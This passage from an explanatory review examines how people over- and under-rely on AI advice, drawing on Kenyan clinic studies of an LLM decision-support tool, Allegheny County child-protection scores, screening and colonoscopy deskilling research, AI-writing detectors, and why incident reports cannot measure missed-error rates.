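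Private information helps only if people recognise when they have it. The same overview describes experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people gave an algorithm's advice about the same weight whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. They followed the advice too closely when their own information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. Telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. For example, a loan officer who knows that the AI's recommendation already accounts for a missed payment has less reason to count it again.

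Employers also choose where to use human judgement. The Zhejiang lender brought back loan officers when it sought customers for whom soft information seemed likely to matter. Laboratory participants usually have to review whatever cases the researchers select, including many where they can add nothing. A company whose staff regularly made the AI's decisions worse might stop asking them to review those decisions, or be less willing to let researchers study its staff.

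Real incentives probably explain less of the difference, because they can encourage mistakes as well as careful checking. Officers in Zhejiang who were behind their colleagues in approved loans contributed less to profits, and the lay participants in Chan's loan experiment avoided explanations when their bonuses depended on repayment.

Professionals are not always alert, even when the task resembles their normal work. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and tested the prediction that people make less effort when the AI is better. Yang and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that recruiters made worse choices when they trusted a high-performing AI too much.

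## Records from clinics, child protection and universities

Clinics, child-protection agencies and universities rarely have as clear a measure of who was right as lenders, who can compare an AI's recommendations with borrowers' repayments. Researchers have therefore asked experts to judge past decisions or compared periods with and without AI. Because nobody planted the errors in these systems, the evidence is more realistic than an experiment's, but it is harder to establish which outputs were wrong.

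### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a private company, runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who are not doctors but diagnose and prescribe. In February 2024 the company added a tool called AI Consult to its medical records software. Clinicians could press a button to send their notes on a patient, without the patient's name, to an OpenAI language model, which returned comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment.

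*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes how a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which the clinician had asked for the longest version of the advice. The reviewers compared the clinician's original notes, the model's response and the final notes.

Reviewers judged that 99% of the responses agreed with local guidelines and that 3.4% contained made-up or inaccurate content. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%), most often an unsuitable drug or a failure to mention a serious possible diagnosis. In 67 of these cases, the advice appeared at least partly in the final visit notes, though follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

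Clinicians ignored good advice much more often. They changed nothing in 62% of visits. In 420 visits they kept a potentially harmful plan from their original notes, in 362 of them despite helpful guidance from the model. They reduced or removed such a risk in only 118 visits.

Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice, and conclude that they were much more likely to follow harmful guidance. The comparison is probably misleading. The researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases and found that most involved an omission, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. If a clinician prescribes the wrong antibiotic and the model approves it, the antibiotic will appear in the final notes even if the clinician never reads the response. The 58% therefore includes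 cases in which clinicians did nothing in response to the advice, whereas acting on beneficial advice usually meant changing the notes.

The model's approval could still have done harm by reassuring a clinician who would otherwise have reconsidered, but the study had no comparison group to measure this. The ratings were also subjective, and 10 of the 37 most serious cases came from a single reviewer. Clinicians may have used the tool mainly for difficult patients, so the 7.8% figure might not apply to ordinary visits.

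### How poor alerts cost the tool its users' confidence

Clinicians had reasons to be wary of the model. In Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, staff reported that it sometimes recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya or tests their clinics did not usually do. Four reported that it had misidentified medicines, for example by classifying a local cough syrup as an antibiotic.

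A clinician can spot that kind of mistake at once, but it is little evidence of whether the model is right about a patient's anaemia. Agweyu and colleagues argue that such mistakes led clinicians to ignore good advice as well. This is plausible, but the interviews did not test whether people who noticed the mistakes went on to ignore more advice. Overall, staff said they grew more confident as they received training and support from colleagues, and use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months.

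In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that checked the notes automatically. It showed a green tick if it found no problems, a yellow bell for moderate ones and a red pop-up for serious ones. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but did not have to follow it. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that early versions overwhelmed their testers. The software raised red alerts for minor gaps in a patient's history, and acknowledging one alert could trigger another about a section the clinician was still writing. Penda made the criteria less strict because clinicians start to ignore a system that interrupts them too often.

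Korom and colleagues then compared 39,849 visits to clinicians, about half of whom Penda had randomly assigned to have the tool. At first, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. The rate was similar for clinicians without it, whose alerts the software recorded but did not display, so showing the alerts made little difference. Penda then made the software faster, coached the clinicians and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. After that, the rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

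Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to independent physicians who did not know which clinicians had it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts gave them a reason to resolve alerts whether or not the software was right, although the lower error rates suggest that following it helped on balance.

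The physicians' ratings also show how reliable each colour was as a confidence signal. The table gives the share of visits in which the physicians found an error, grouped by the last colour the software produced. It includes visits in which the clinician could not see the colour.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
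| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

A red alert about treatment was a useful warning, but a green tick gave little reassurance, because the physicians still found a treatment error in a third of the visits with a green tick. For tests, the colours were no help. Some of these errors were debatable, since two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

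A later randomised trial in the same clinics tested whether the tool improved patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) is consistent with no effect. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Expert reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with the tool more highly than those of clinicians without it.

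The trial's reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts. They considered 918 mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Few of those can have involved following unsafe advice, because so little of it was unsafe. In most, clinicians probably did not fully follow good advice.

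Distrust may not explain all of this. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient before the software objected, and were uncomfortable about going back on them. The reviewers also saw only the records, while the clinician had seen the patient.

### Miscalculated scores in child protection

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault produced wrong risk scores in real child-protection cases, an error that researchers could not ethically have introduced on purpose. Call screeners at the county's hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, based on public records, that predicted whether a child would be removed from home or become the subject of another report. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the software marked the report for mandatory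 investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

The county later discovered that the software had sometimes read information in its databases as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that screeners had seen with recalculated ones. The fault had created a natural experiment, because it, rather than a researcher, determined who received a wrong score. For example, two families might both have been given a score of 12 when one should have had 17. Screeners who relied only on the score would have investigated families with a correct 12 and families with an incorrect 12 equally often.

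When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. When investigation should have been mandatory, they investigated at about the same rate however low the displayed score was.

Screeners were worse at discounting scores that were too high, and clearly discounted them only in the highest range. They investigated 57% of the reports that the software had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66% of all reports it marked as mandatory. Screeners would have investigated some of the wrongly marked families anyway, so the 57% is not a rate of commission errors. They investigated about 45% of all reports in the study.

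The screeners heard the call and could look up the family's history with child-protection services, any criminal records and hundreds of other details. If the software had counted a family's earlier reports as zero, the reports were still on file. The screeners had also learned to do the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing them the software's inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged them from opening the original records.

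The screeners could make a better decision than they would have by following the score, without noticing that the score was wrong. Someone who hears an alarming call and reads a long history of neglect may investigate regardless of the score. This protects well against a faulty score, but the county would not learn from it that its software was broken.

The wrong scores were also not random, because reading information as zero affects only families with something on record. Families whose scores were too low may therefore have differed from others with the same displayed score. The correct score was only the prediction the model was meant to give, though it carried some information. When screeners investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county offered services in more than half of the cases with underestimated scores and 15% of the others. Many of the errors were small,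 and nobody knows how the screeners would have handled the same reports with the correct score or no score. The study therefore shows that the screeners did not follow the scores blindly, but not how many bad decisions the wrong scores caused.

### What mammography trials reveal about readers' decisions

The Swedish screening trial described earlier, in which AI-supported reading found more cancers, offers some evidence on how readers treat AI flags in routine work. According to Sánchez, an interim analysis of about 80,000 women found a false-positive rate of 1.5% with or without AI. Readers called back 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without it. The "elevated risk" category of the AI evaluated earlier wrongly included 13.7% of women without cancer. If the Swedish program flagged even roughly as many, its readers must have dismissed most of the false flags.

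It is harder to tell how the readers handled the cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, so about one in five was still missed with AI. The program may have left some of these unmarked, as in the experiment in which screening readers overlooked many unmarked tumours. It may have marked others that the readers then dismissed. The first group could include omission errors and the second would be underreliance, but the trial's overall results combine them.

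The trial also compared two ways of organising the work, with AI-supported reading cutting the readers' workload by 44%, so the difference in detection does not isolate the effect of showing a reader the program's marks. To measure that effect, a screening programme would have to record what the AI marked, what each reader decided and which women later turned out to have cancer. It would also need unaided readings of similar mammograms.

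### Loss of skill after using AI

Deskilling, or loss of skill, is different from automation bias, which concerns whether people check an AI's output. Deskilled people may check the output and still not find the error. A doctor who can no longer recognise a small tumour will miss it however carefully they check. The way to detect deskilling is to test people without the AI.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied records from four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The centres had introduced software that points out possible growths during the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies from before the software's introduction with later ones that doctors performed without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones.

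Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to the medical news site The Hospitalist. The researchers told the site that they had expected at most a small effect in such an experienced group, and that they saw the fall in detection rates as a sign of a real change in behaviour. The fall was larger at the centres that had started with higher rates.

The design cannot show that the software caused the fall. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warning that other factors might have influenced the findings. There was no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes over the same period could have contributed. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may also have differed from those examined before. Even the larger fall at the best centres could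 have occurred without any effect from the software, because a centre with an unusually good rate in one period tends to have a more ordinary one in the next.

Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may not have lost the ability to recognise adenomas. They might have become used to waiting for a prompt and searched less carefully when none came. Either change would lower the detection rate in the same way, but doctors could probably reverse this habit faster than a loss of skill.

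A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
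|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate differed significantly before and after using AI. But the results do not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors would normally have improved over the several years of the study, which could have hidden some loss. The study also did not count growths under 5 millimetres. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, software mainly helped doctors find small adenomas, so those may be the ones they would stop noticing without it.

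During the study by Korom and colleagues in Kenya, the share of visits in which the software's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and barely changed among the others. The researchers interpret this as clinicians learning from the tool. The clinicians may have become better at treating patients, or at writing notes that avoided a red response. A period without the tool would have helped to show which, but the study did not include one.

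Loss of skill can also make automation bias look smaller than it is. Suppose doctors originally caught 70 of 100 cancers that an AI would miss. After years of using it, they catch 50 when working alone and 40 with the AI. An experiment at that point would show that doctors catch 10 fewer of these cancers with the AI than without it, although they now catch 30 fewer with it than they did before they started using it.

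### Universities and AI-writing detectors

An AI-writing detector gives an essay a score meant to show how much of it a language model wrote. In October 2025 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called the figures substantially overstated. It had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and in March 2025 it stopped using the detector made by the software company Turnitin.

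The share of dismissed cases does not measure how often the detector was wrong, because a university may dismiss a case it can't prove and may punish a student who did nothing wrong. The totals also don't show how much weight staff gave to the score.

An AI-writing detector gives an examiner very little to check. A plagiarism report can show the student's paragraph next to the source it matches, so the examiner can compare them. But a detector's score is about how the student produced the essay, and the finished essay contains no record of that. Highlighting the suspicious sentences does not help much, because the examiner still has nothing to compare them with.

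Even an accurate detector can produce many false accusations. Suppose it flags 80% of AI-written essays and 2% of the rest. If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, it will flag 80 of those and 18 that students wrote themselves, so 18% of the accused students will be innocent. If only 20 are AI-written, it will flag 16 of those and about 20 that students wrote themselves, so more than half of the accused will be innocent. The score looks the same in both cases, and the examiner doesn't know how many students used AI.

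Better evidence has to come from outside the score. An examiner can look for invented references, read earlier drafts or ask the student to explain the argument. But an honest student may not have kept drafts, and a student who used AI may understand the essay well enough to discuss it. If the university treats the score as proof unless the student can refute it, the student has to do the checking that the examiner could not.

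An examiner may also take a low score as proof that the student wrote the essay and so overlook an invented reference, which would be an omission error. The university will rarely find out about such mistakes, because a student who used AI undetected has no reason to report it.

### Why incident reports cannot give a rate

Organisations often rely on incident reports to find out whether an AI system is safe. During the study by Korom and colleagues, Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven about patients whose clinicians had the AI tool and five about patients whose clinicians did not. Yet the independent physicians' ratings imply that treatment errors occurred in more than half of the visits without the tool, which would be over 10,000 visits. Many of those errors were probably harmless, but the gap shows that staff report few of the errors that occur.

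Someone has to notice an error before anyone can report it. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer, Njeri, who credits AI Consult with helping her catch signs of a heart defect in an infant. Without it, she says, "That child would have just gone home." The clinic would then have had no error to report unless the child fell ill and someone linked the illness to the visit.

Reports can also leave the cause unclear. One of the seven concerned an infant who died after the software had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. At that stage, the alerts did not appear reliably and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them, so the clinician may have dismissed the warnings or never seen them. In three other reports, the software had failed to suggest a safer course, for example when a clinician prescribed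 an unsuitable drug in early pregnancy. These clinicians may have taken the lack of a suggestion as reassurance, or they might have made the same mistakes without the software.

The rate of missed errors is the number of AI errors that staff missed divided by the total number of AI errors. Incident reports include an unknown fraction of the missed errors and do not show the total. Suppose two clinics each receive 100 wrong outputs. Staff at the first miss 80 and report 2 of them, while staff at the second miss 20 and report 10. The second clinic has five times as many reports, although its staff missed a quarter as many errors. To estimate the real rate, experts would have to check a random sample of all outputs, including those that nobody complained about.
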